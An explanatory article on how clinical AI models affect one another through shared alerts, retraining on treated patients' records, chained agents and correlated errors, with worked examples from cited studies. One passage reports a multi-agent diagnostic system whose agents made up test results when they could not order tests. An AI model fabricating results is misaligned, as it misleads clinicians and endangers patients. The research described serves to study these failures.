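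Alerts can also interfere with one another directly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists shared triggers and overlapping workflows among the causes of malfunction, along with software releases and changes in hospital policy.

Nobody knows how common these failures are, since most of the evidence is collected cases. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, which concluded that malfunctions were widespread and that existing checks were inadequate to catch them before they reached users. An alert that wrongly stops firing is especially hard to notice, because staff may assume that no patient needed it. A second tool for the same condition could help. If two sepsis models usually agree and one suddenly stops firing while the other continues, staff have a reason to check for a fault.

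### When disagreement is useful

In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) propose deliberately running several different models and preserving their disagreements for the clinician to consider. A model trained mostly on patients from one region, for example, might recognize a disease that the others miss. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi explains that, to avoid overloading clinicians, the screen would normally show only the consensus and a measure of uncertainty, with minority opinions available on request.

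The evidence so far is a demonstration in a 2025 preprint by Abtahi and colleagues, which used more than 30 language models and 12 invented cases. The share of models supporting the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. Agreement was generally lower for rare or regional diseases, which suggests that disagreement can point to a difficult case.

But models can agree on an inaccurate diagnosis. In the case labelled sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect the heart, 95% of the models agreed on heart failure. If sarcoidosis was the intended answer, nearly all of them gave a diagnosis that left out the underlying disease. A model's origin may also be a poor guide to its strengths. In the case about familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 times for US models.

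Disagreement is most informative when the models make independent errors. *OPERA* (2026), a paper on medical image analysis, gives the standard argument that agreement suggests reliability if models err independently and each is right more than half the time. Suppose three models err independently and each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model. A clinician could reasonably rely more on a unanimous answer and order another test after a split. If the models were built alike and tend to fail together, a unanimous answer is much weaker evidence.

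A hospital could also average the models' predictions instead of showing the disagreement. *OPERA* cites a result that explains why this can work: the squared error of the average equals the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. If two models estimate a patient's risk at 10% and 50% and the correct figure is 20%, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. The variance is 0.04, so the average of 30% has a squared error of only 0.01. But a doctor who saw only the 30% would not know how widely the models disagreed, which is information that Abtahi and colleagues want to keep.

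A disagreement between tools is worth showing only if their outputs are comparable and clinicians have the time and means to resolve it. Two sepsis models may differ only because their makers defined sepsis differently or the hospital set different thresholds. A specialist planning radiotherapy can examine the places where two models outline a tumour differently, but a night nurse with two conflicting sepsis scores may have no quick way to tell which is right.

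The conflicting recommendations about fluids could be useful even though neither tool has made a mistake. A doctor who sees both can tell that treating the infection could strain the patient's heart, and might give fluid in smaller amounts and check the patient's breathing after each one.

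## Models that change the data other models rely on

Tools can also affect each other through patients' records, months apart, without anyone seeing both outputs. This is harder to catch than conflicting advice about fluids, which a doctor can see on the screen and reconcile. Hospitals and software makers use records to check whether a model still works and to retrain it on more recent patients. For example, hospitals can tune Epic's second sepsis model on their own records. If another tool changed how those patients fared, the retrained model learns from the changed outcomes.

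Suppose a hospital runs model A, which predicts deterioration, and model B, which predicts death.

1. A flags a patient whose blood pressure and lab results look dangerous.
2. Staff treat the patient early, and the patient survives.
3. The record now pairs dangerous measurements with a good outcome.
4. Analysts later judge B against this record, or retrain B on it.

### How a prevented death misleads the next model

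Suppose 1,000 patients with dangerous measurements each have a 40% risk of death without early treatment and a 10% risk with it. The hospital trained B before it had A, so B predicts 400 deaths. Once staff treat everyone A flags, 100 patients die. B now looks badly calibrated because its predicted risks are four times the observed rate, although it still correctly predicts how many would die without early treatment.

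Suppose there are also 1,000 patients with milder signs, whose risk is 15%. A doesn't flag them, and staff don't treat them early.

| | Dangerous measurements | Milder signs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without early treatment | 40% | 15% |
| Deaths with A in use | 100 | 150 |
| B's prediction before retraining | 40% | 15% |
| B's prediction after retraining | 10% | 15% |

After retraining, B ranks the patients with milder signs as the higher risk. Its forecast of 10% deaths in the sicker group is correct under current care, and does harm only if the hospital uses B to choose whom to treat. Suppose the hospital retires A and gives early treatment to the 1,000 patients whom B ranks highest. The milder group then gets the treatment, and deaths in the sicker group return to 400. Even if treatment prevents three-quarters of deaths in the milder group, total deaths across the two groups rise from 250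 to about 438.

The ranking flips only if A's alerts prevent more than 62.5% of deaths in the sicker group. If staff acted on half of the alerts, 250 of these patients would die, and a retrained B would estimate their risk at 25%, still above 15%.

Keeping old records also helps. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of feedback loops in which models retrained on the full history held up better than models updated only on recent data. In the example, equal numbers of old and new patients would put the sicker group's average risk at 25%. But if each year adds 1,000 treated patients, the average falls to 15% after five years and below that afterward. A long history, however, makes a model slower to pick up real changes, such as a new disease.

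### Simulations with 130,000 admissions

The central study of this problem is a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. It used records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission to intensive care. ACP Internist gives the losses in each scenario.

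| What the hospital does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If these are relative losses, as the wording suggests, a mortality model's specificity would fall from 90% to between 55% and 82% after one retraining. Among 950 patients who were going to survive, false alarms would rise from 95 to between roughly 170 and 430, so damage to the records could lead to extra alerts for nurses.

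A kidney model can damage a mortality model because the two outcomes are linked. Some patients who would have died after a kidney injury survive because staff used the kidney model to prevent it, so a mortality model built later learns to associate their measurements with a fairly low risk of death. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that nobody knows all the links between outcomes. This makes it hard to tell which records are still safe to train on once any model has influenced care.

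Two models in use at once can interfere with each other even if neither is retrained. Suppose a kidney model and a mortality model both run at 8 a.m. on the same lab results, and staff treat the patient based on the kidney score. The mortality score is then out of date because it reflects the patient's condition before treatment. Rerunning the mortality model on new measurements would help, but Mount Sinai warns that collecting them can be costly or impractical.

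Researchers running any such simulation have to assume how often staff will act on a prediction and how often their action will prevent the outcome, because past records can't supply either number. The losses grow as either number rises. The real values may be low. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, New York clinicians accepted about 19% of reminders. If staff acted on A's alerts that rarely, about 343 of the 1,000 sicker patients would still die, and B's predictions would barely change. In Wilson and colleagues' trial, an alert for kidney injury made no overall difference to outcomes, so it would have changed little in the records another model might learn from. But that alert fired after the injury had begun, and an earlier prediction might do more good.

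The danger is therefore greatest for effective tools. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, said the findings were a reason to maintain models carefully, not to regard them as unreliable. The researchers advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it.

### Why a working model can look worse

A model can appear to fail because staff acted on its alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a model flagged 40 of the 50 who had a condition and raised 95 false alarms. Suppose the condition is a kidney injury, and staff prevent 30 of those 40 injuries by acting on the alerts.

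| | If nobody acts on alerts | If staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, injury | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged, no injury | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged, injury | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, no injury | 855 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7% |

Injuries fall from 50 to 20, but in a routine check the model would appear to miss half of all cases and to be wrong in 93% of its alerts, so a hospital might switch it off.

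Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced this effect with a published model. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they used a chosen probability to decide whether to change the record to show one. If that patient later had the bad outcome, they then used a second probability to decide whether to remove it from the record. As both probabilities approached 1, the model's area under the curve fell significantly, although its predictions had not changed.

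They also derived a correction that adds back the bad outcomes the model prevented. A hospital can estimate that number from how many more patients received the treatment and how well it works for them. In the example, the model prevented 30 injuries among 135 flagged patients. Adding these back gives (10 + 30) / 135, or 30%, the original positive predictive value. In their simulations, this kind of correction closely matched the true figures, whereas uncorrected sensitivity and positive predictive value were off by about 40% and 65% when an extra 16% of patients received the treatment.

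The correction needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and getting one usually requires assuming that the analysts have measured every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. Nobody can test that assumption from the records alone. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, but many hospital scores update throughout the day.

In one of Ansari and colleagues' scenarios, something else, such as a newer predictive model, prompted the same treatment. The older model's positive predictive value then looked too low even when that model had caused no extra treatment. The counts in the right-hand column of the table above would be the same if staff had ignored the model's alerts but treated the same patients because of another tool. A hospital that blamed the older model for its falling accuracy would be wrong, and retraining that model would lead it to rate these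 patients as low-risk.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

How accuracy changes depends on how staff respond to a bad prognosis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two cases. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead to extra follow-up that keeps the patient out of hospital, making the prediction self-defeating. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, making the prediction self-fulfilling.

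*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk. In the main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer on average. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

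Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow-growing group but drops to 20% in the fast-growing group. Under the new policy, 100 more patients die within six months, yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. In simulations with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised the area by more than 0.1, even when the effects were not extreme.

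They showed that a change in the area under the curve can mean either benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treated before.

| Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If the area rises | If the area falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Low-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
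| Everybody | Low-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because the model changes treatment for only one of two groups. In the radiotherapy example, patients with slow-growing tumours get the same care as before, so a wider gap must mean that the other patients are doing worse. Hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, and most models sort patients into more than two groups. A second model could also invalidate this inference by improving care for the slow-growing group at the same time. The gap would then widen for two reasons, and the area under the curve couldn't distinguish between them.

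The problem is clearer from the model's calibration, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Either the treatment policy stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. So a hospital should expect a useful model to become miscalibrated, and should check whether outcomes were better or worse than predicted. If fewer patients die than predicted, the model may be helping, but the hospital may instead be admitting healthier patients, or another tool may be responsible.

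Retraining removes this warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance above 10%, so these patients do not get it and die. Retrained on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. It is now well calibrated, but if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will never show it because none of them receive the treatment.

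A beneficial deployment doesn't explain every poor result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it might help explain findings like the low accuracy of the original Epic Sepsis Model in the 2021 outside test. It may have had some effect there, but it can't have been the main problem. The model flagged 843 stays with sepsis and missed about 1,700. For its sensitivity to have been 80% without any treatment effect, about 6,800 of the 6,971 flagged stays would have had to be heading for sepsis, and the alerts would have had to prevent nearly 6,000 cases.

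### When retraining settles down

Computer scientists call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts because people act on it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use and is written D(θ) for a model with parameters θ.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and explains its two main goals. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is lower than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would produce. Neither property implies the other. Stability is easier to check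 because it concerns only one model and its own data, while optimality requires knowing what data every alternative would produce.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple formula for repeated retraining:

new prediction = s + β × current prediction

Here s is the part of the risk that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. Without any adjustment, retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. In medicine β will often be negative, because a higher predicted risk leads to more treatment and fewer bad outcomes.

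For the 1,000 sicker patients, s is 40%. Suppose the hospital uses a single model and treats none of them if their predicted risk is 0%, all of them if it is 40%, and a proportional share in between. Then β is −0.75, because a prediction of 40% leads to treatment that lowers the risk by 30 points.

| | Predicted risk | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 100 |
| After one retraining | 10% | 325 |
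| After two | 32.5% | 156 |
| After three | 15.6% | 283 |
| In the long run | 22.9% | 229 |

Retraining converges to a stable point where predictions match outcomes exactly, but 129 more patients die than with the original, badly calibrated model. If error is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the performatively optimal prediction is 31%, which leads to about 168 deaths. Neither reaching a stable point nor minimizing error is the same as saving the most patients.

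Hardt shows that when feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to converge, a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. The resulting predictions are too low, but they still rank patients by underlying risk if the feedback is equally strong for every patient. In a hospital, some patients respond to treatment much better than others, so the ranking may be wrong.

Hardt also shows how to recover the feedback strength, β, from three successive models. In the table, predictions go from 40% to 10% to 32.5%. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = 22.5 / −30 = −0.75. The underlying risk is then 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 40%. A hospital could in principle learn the untreated risk this way without deliberately withholding treatment from anyone. But the calculation fails if anything else changes between retrainings, including the arrival of another model.

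Many hospitals treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, rather than treating in proportion to risk. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that outcomes then change abruptly at the threshold, which violates a condition of earlier convergence proofs. Suppose staff treat only patients with a predicted risk of death above 20%. If the model predicts 40%, staff treat those patients and their death rate is 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, so staff stop treating, and the death rate returns to 40%. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and no single prediction is stable.

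Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can be stable even then. In this example, the hospital could predict exactly 20% a third of the time and just above 20% otherwise. Two-thirds of patients would get treatment, and the average death rate would be 20%, matching the predictions. But 200 patients in 1,000 would die, twice as many as if everyone got treatment, so a hospital would have little reason to want this kind of stability. Their method also needs more deployments as the model grows, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. That might be workable for a website that updates its model every week, but hardly for a hospital that updates its model once a year.

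### Retraining several models at once

With several models, the data for each can depend on all the others. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to this case and defined two kinds of equilibrium. At a stable equilibrium, no deployer could fit its current data better by retraining. At a Nash equilibrium, no deployer could reduce its error by switching models while the others kept theirs, even after allowing for how the switch would change the data.

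*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of banks that each predict who will default on a loan. If one bank becomes stricter, the applicants it rejects go to other banks, so those banks' data change even though their models have not changed.

Under Hardt's formula, two models that are stable separately can be unstable together. Suppose two models predict the same risk, which is 40% without treatment, and each percentage point predicted by either model lowers the observed risk by 0.6 points. If the hospital uses and retrains only one model, the feedback strength β is −0.6 and the prediction settles at 25%. If it uses both and retrains them at the same time, their combined feedback strength is −1.2. Starting from 20%, both predictions go to 16%, then 20.8%, then about 15%, and each swing is a fifth larger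 than the last.

The hospital could avoid this by retraining the models alternately. Each update then reflects the previous one, and both predictions settle at about 18%. This is only a small linear example, but it suggests that a hospital with two models for the same patients should at least know when each vendor plans to update. Testing either model alone could not reveal the problem, because each would converge on its own.

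The general results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues assign each deployer a ratio, which is higher when its data respond more strongly to the deployed models, and assume that the squares of these ratios add up to less than 1. If every ratio is 0.5, the squares add up to 0.75 for three deployers, which meets the condition, but to 1 for four, which does not. Retraining might still converge with four deployers, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

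*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, removes the limit on feedback strength by again allowing mixtures. If every deployer uses a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the whole history of their models, taken as a random mixture, is stable. Like the results for one model, this result covers how well predictions fit the data but does not establish how patients fare.

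### What real records add

Vaid and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues both measured losses in simulations, and the theory concerns idealized models. Studies of real patients support separate steps of the mechanism, but none described here follows it from one hospital model to another.

In the best-known precedent, doctors rather than a model changed the data. *Predicting Acute Kidney Injury at Hospital Re-entry* (2018) cites a study of pneumonia in which patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous, systematically received preferential treatment. Their good outcomes effectively reversed the labels a model would learn from. The paper warns that the same could happen with kidney injury. A patient with a high-risk history may avoid it because staff took care, while a low-risk patient may develop it after receiving a harmful drug.

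Staff actions can also become part of a model's inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalized adults. The Epic Sepsis Model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected the disease. If another tool had prompted those tests, its alert might be part of the reason the sepsis score rose, and the two tools would seem to confirm each other.

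A recent deployment shows how hard it is to interpret a change in accuracy. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports on a model that predicts death after surgery. Its area under the curve fell modestly on live data. Clinicians intervened in some cases because of the model's output, and the deaths they prevented could have caused part of the fall. The different mix of patients could also explain it, since the original data included outpatients and the new data covered only inpatients.

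Replacing a national score raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new risk score for Scotland, designed to replace earlier scores already in use and built from the 2013 to 2018 records of about 4.8 million residents. Some of those residents may have avoided an emergency admission because a doctor acted on an older score. The researchers discuss how to update such a score safely.

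One solution is to predict a patient's risk under a stated treatment. Model B would then estimate a 40% risk without early treatment and 10% with it, and retraining on treated patients would not make the sicker group look safe. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomized trials, though ordinary records may be enough if researchers can adjust for why some patients received treatment and others did not. Ansari and colleagues point out that simply adding the treatment as another input can make things worse, because sicker patients often get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

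*Making predictions under interventions* tried several approaches on records from New Zealand patients, the same records that a heart-risk model already in use is based on. Many of these patients had started treatment during follow-up, so even the model's basic estimate was of risk under usual care, not risk without treatment. The approaches gave different answers, and the researchers had no correct answer to compare them with.

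## Models fed by other models, and errors they share

In a chain, one model's output is another model's input, so the first can affect the second without changing anyone's treatment. For example, if an AI scribe leaves a symptom out of a note, a risk score calculated from that note won't account for the symptom.

Two models can also fail together even when neither uses the other's output. Their errors have a common cause if they were trained on the same data, come from the same vendor or use the same base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks. Suppose a hospital buys a second clot detector to check the first, and both were trained on scans from one type of scanner. Both could miss a clot that looks different on the hospital's newer scanner.

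*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* describes a hospital platform in which one emergency visit sets off a chain of seven AI agents. The first assesses how urgent the case is, and later ones assign a bed, order imaging, write the note, check the billing codes and submit the insurance claim.

*Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how an error could spread. Agent A classifies fractures on X-rays for two other agents, one that prioritizes rooms and one that helps with triage. If A labels a complex fracture as simple, both of the other agents act on the mistake. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and lists such spreading errors among seven ethical problems. The review collects arguments rather than error rates.

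### When a better part makes the chain worse

Programmers specify what each module of ordinary software must do, so they can improve one module without breaking the others. A learned model has no such specification, and models that take its output as input adapt to whatever it produces, including its mistakes.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) analyses self-defeating improvements, in which an upstream model becomes more accurate but a downstream model that uses its output becomes less accurate, even after it is retrained. This can happen because the new output lacks information that the downstream model needs. The downstream model may also be too simple to use the new output, or have too few training examples to learn how.

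When a model uses the outputs of two others, the errors in those outputs may cancel out until someone corrects one of the two models. Suppose one model estimates how much fluid a patient has taken in, another estimates how much the patient has lost, and a third uses the difference to predict fluid overload. Two patients have each taken in 2,000 ml and lost 1,500 ml. Both estimates are 300 ml too high for the first patient and 300 ml too low for the second, perhaps because both models use the same wrong admission time, but the difference is still correct at 500 ml. When the vendor corrects only the intake model, the difference becomes 200 ml for the first patient and 800 ml for the second.

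| | Intake estimate | Loss estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, before the fix | 2,300 ml | 1,800 ml | 500 ml |
| Second patient, before the fix | 1,700 ml | 1,200 ml | 500 ml |
| First patient, after the fix | 2,000 ml | 1,800 ml | 200 ml |
| Second patient, after the fix | 2,000 ml | 1,200 ml | 800 ml |

The intake model is now perfect, but the difference is wrong for both patients. Retraining the third model can't fully fix this, because its inputs don't show whether a patient's loss estimate is too high or too low.

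Wu and colleagues also describe an upgrade to one of two upstream models that makes its predictions identical to the other's. The old version was less accurate but supplied information the other model lacked.

"Fixes That Fail" measured self-defeating improvements in a system that a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But one car detector's score, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and another's fell from 33.6 to 32.8. The new version was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were.

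One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres. Noisier data about distant pedestrians had probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

Better upstream models are still usually worth having. The first car detector scored 68.1 with true distances. But these tests allowed for retraining after each change. In a hospital, the scribe and the risk score may come from different companies, and the second company may not know that the first has updated its product.

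### A system built from the best components

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining the best individual components produces the best diagnostic chain. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who came to one hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon).

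The researchers split diagnosis into three tasks: requesting examinations and tests, marking lab results as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses. In a single-agent system, one language model did all three. In a multi-agent system, a separate agent did each task and passed on its results.

1. The researchers used 20 cases to write the instructions and divided the rest into two halves of 1,190.
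2. On the first half, eight models each worked alone. GPT-4o scored best at requesting tests, GPT-4.1 at marking lab results (85.4% correct) and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis (78.0% correct).
3. They combined these three winners into a system they called Best of Breed.
4. On the second half, they compared it with the eight single agents and 25 other multi-agent systems.

| System | Correct diagnoses |
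|---|---|
| Top multi-agent system | 77.4% |
| Top single agent | 75.6% |
| Best of Breed | 67.7% |

The top system's lead is probably a little exaggerated, since it was the best of many systems tested on the same cases. But Best of Breed beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents. Overall, multi-agent systems were about as accurate as single agents, winning 52.9% of the pairwise comparisons.

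Best of Breed also made up test results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the top system. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential test, such as a scan for pancreatitis. Gemini Flash could request a missing scan when it worked alone, but in the chain it was assigned only the diagnosis. It tried to order tests anyway and made up the results.

The way Bedi and colleagues chose the best test-requester seems to matter more than the incompatibility between agents that they blame. They divided the share of guideline-recommended categories a model covered by the number of tests it requested, which favors models that request few tests. In Best of Breed, GPT-4o covered 46% of the categories, compared with 71% for Gemini Flash in the top system. Across all the systems, this ratio barely correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

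Their full results allow a rough estimate of how much was interaction. The table shows the accuracy of four of the multi-agent systems.

| Model requesting tests | Gemini Flash diagnoses | GPT-4o diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.0% |

Replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o as the test-requester lowers accuracy by 8.2 points when Gemini Flash diagnoses and by 6.3 points when GPT-4o does. Most of the loss therefore occurs whichever model diagnoses, and the interaction between the two roles is only about two points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the model marking the lab results also varied, and in other systems changing that model alone shifted accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

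The experiment is therefore better evidence that a component's score can measure the wrong thing than that good components can work badly together. A hospital choosing products by their separate scores could still make the same mistake. The study covers only four diseases at one hospital, and newer models may be less prone to inventing results.

### Eighty tasks at once

A later study from Mount Sinai seems to favour dividing the work. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting details from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool.

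| Tasks in the batch | Orchestrated agents correct | Single agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| 80 | 65.3% | 16.6% |

These are averages over four models. Two of the models failed to return a valid answer for many of the largest single-agent batches, but the gap was also wide for the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, at 91.4% against 33.9% for 80 tasks.

The two studies measured different things. The worker agents at Mount Sinai never read each other's answers, so one agent's mistake could not affect another's answer, and within each run they all used the same base model. Each task also had one exact answer, while Bedi and colleagues' systems had to decide what to find out about a patient and when to stop. Klang and colleagues mainly showed that a model does badly with 80 unrelated tasks in one conversation. They did not test giving a single agent one task at a time, which might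 give a hospital much of the same benefit. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* says the next step is testing in clinical settings and cautions that the gains are not automatic.

The single agent's accuracy may explain part of the difference. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, compared the two designs in 35 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Orchestration raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 pairings where the single agent was right 45% of the time or less, and lowered it in 13 of the other 17. This pattern fits the results for Bedi and colleagues' single agents, which were all above 45%, and for Klang and colleagues' agent with 80 tasks, which was far below it. But it doesn't fit the batches of five, where orchestration helped an agent that was right 73% of the time on its own.

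The benefit of using several agents also depends on how much text a model can handle at once. In *OrchBench* (2026), using several agents raised a quality score by 0.302 with a limit of 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), but by only 0.007 with a limit of 128,000.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that agent systems brought small gains but used more than ten times as many tokens and more than doubled the waiting time. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, dividing the work among agents reliably improved the detection of warning signs only when the instructions also included clinical guidelines.

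### Notes that AI writes and AI reads

Some products already both write a note and act on it. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists a scribe that also fills in billing codes. Of the 29 agents in the paper's table, 20 have no peer-reviewed evaluation, including this scribe.

A clinician normally edits the scribe's draft before it enters the record, which may stop some errors and can also change the vocabulary. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the clinicians' final versions to study how clinical terms replace patients' everyday words. A model trained on finished notes may therefore do worse if a hospital feeds it raw drafts.

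Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They added AI-written text to the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models, then had other language models summarize each patient's stay from the combined records.

In the first experiment, the researchers inserted AI summaries of earlier notes, which made up as much as half of the final record. All seven reading models then produced summaries that matched the doctors' own slightly less well than before. The loss was about half as large as the difference between two runs of the same model on the same record. Inserting copied human text or standard filler of the same length mostly had little effect.

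The harm came from what the AI summaries contained, not from AI authorship itself. When a model reworded copied human notes but kept their content, the later summaries were no worse than with the copied notes.

In a second, more worrying experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one passage of a record and add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility. They counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the later summary but not in a summary of the same record without it. With the main reading model, this happened for 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. With five other reading models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

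The summaries nearly always kept the word "possible" or a similar word, but even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests. A clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions and judged 14 to be unsupported diagnoses of the kind intended. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five were likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's care. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference, so a hospital that monitored only overall quality would miss the problem.

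Real scribes may insert such diagnoses much less often than the researchers did, so these figures measure how readily an error passes from one model to the next, not how common such errors are. The reading models also wrote summaries, not risk scores or billing codes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which repetitive notes written by people made models worse at predicting patients' outcomes, so repetition in AI-written notes might do the same.

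### Two checks that miss the same patients

Adding a second model to check the first works well only if the second catches what the first misses. Suppose a hospital uses two clot detectors, each of which misses 10% of clots, and staff investigate whenever either raises a flag. The chance that both miss a clot is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each detector's miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same clots. At ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

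| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 clots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Each detector misses 100 clots in every row, so testing the detectors separately would give the same results for all three rows. But at a correlation of 0.5, the second detector misses 55 of the 100 clots that the first one missed, compared with 10% of all clots.

Misses can be correlated even if the detectors share nothing, because some clots are hard for any detector to see. Suppose a quarter of clots are hard, and each detector misses 35% of those and about 1.7% of the rest, or 10% overall. If the detectors' errors are otherwise independent, 3.1% of all clots are missed by both, three times the 1% expected if the errors were fully independent. Buying from a different vendor would not help patients whose clots are hard to see.

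### People whom every model fails

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied this problem from the point of view of the person being judged. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but this does not help if every employer's software makes the same mistake. They call it a systemic failure when every model fails the same person, and they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. For the two clot detectors with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 5.5% / 1% = 5.5.

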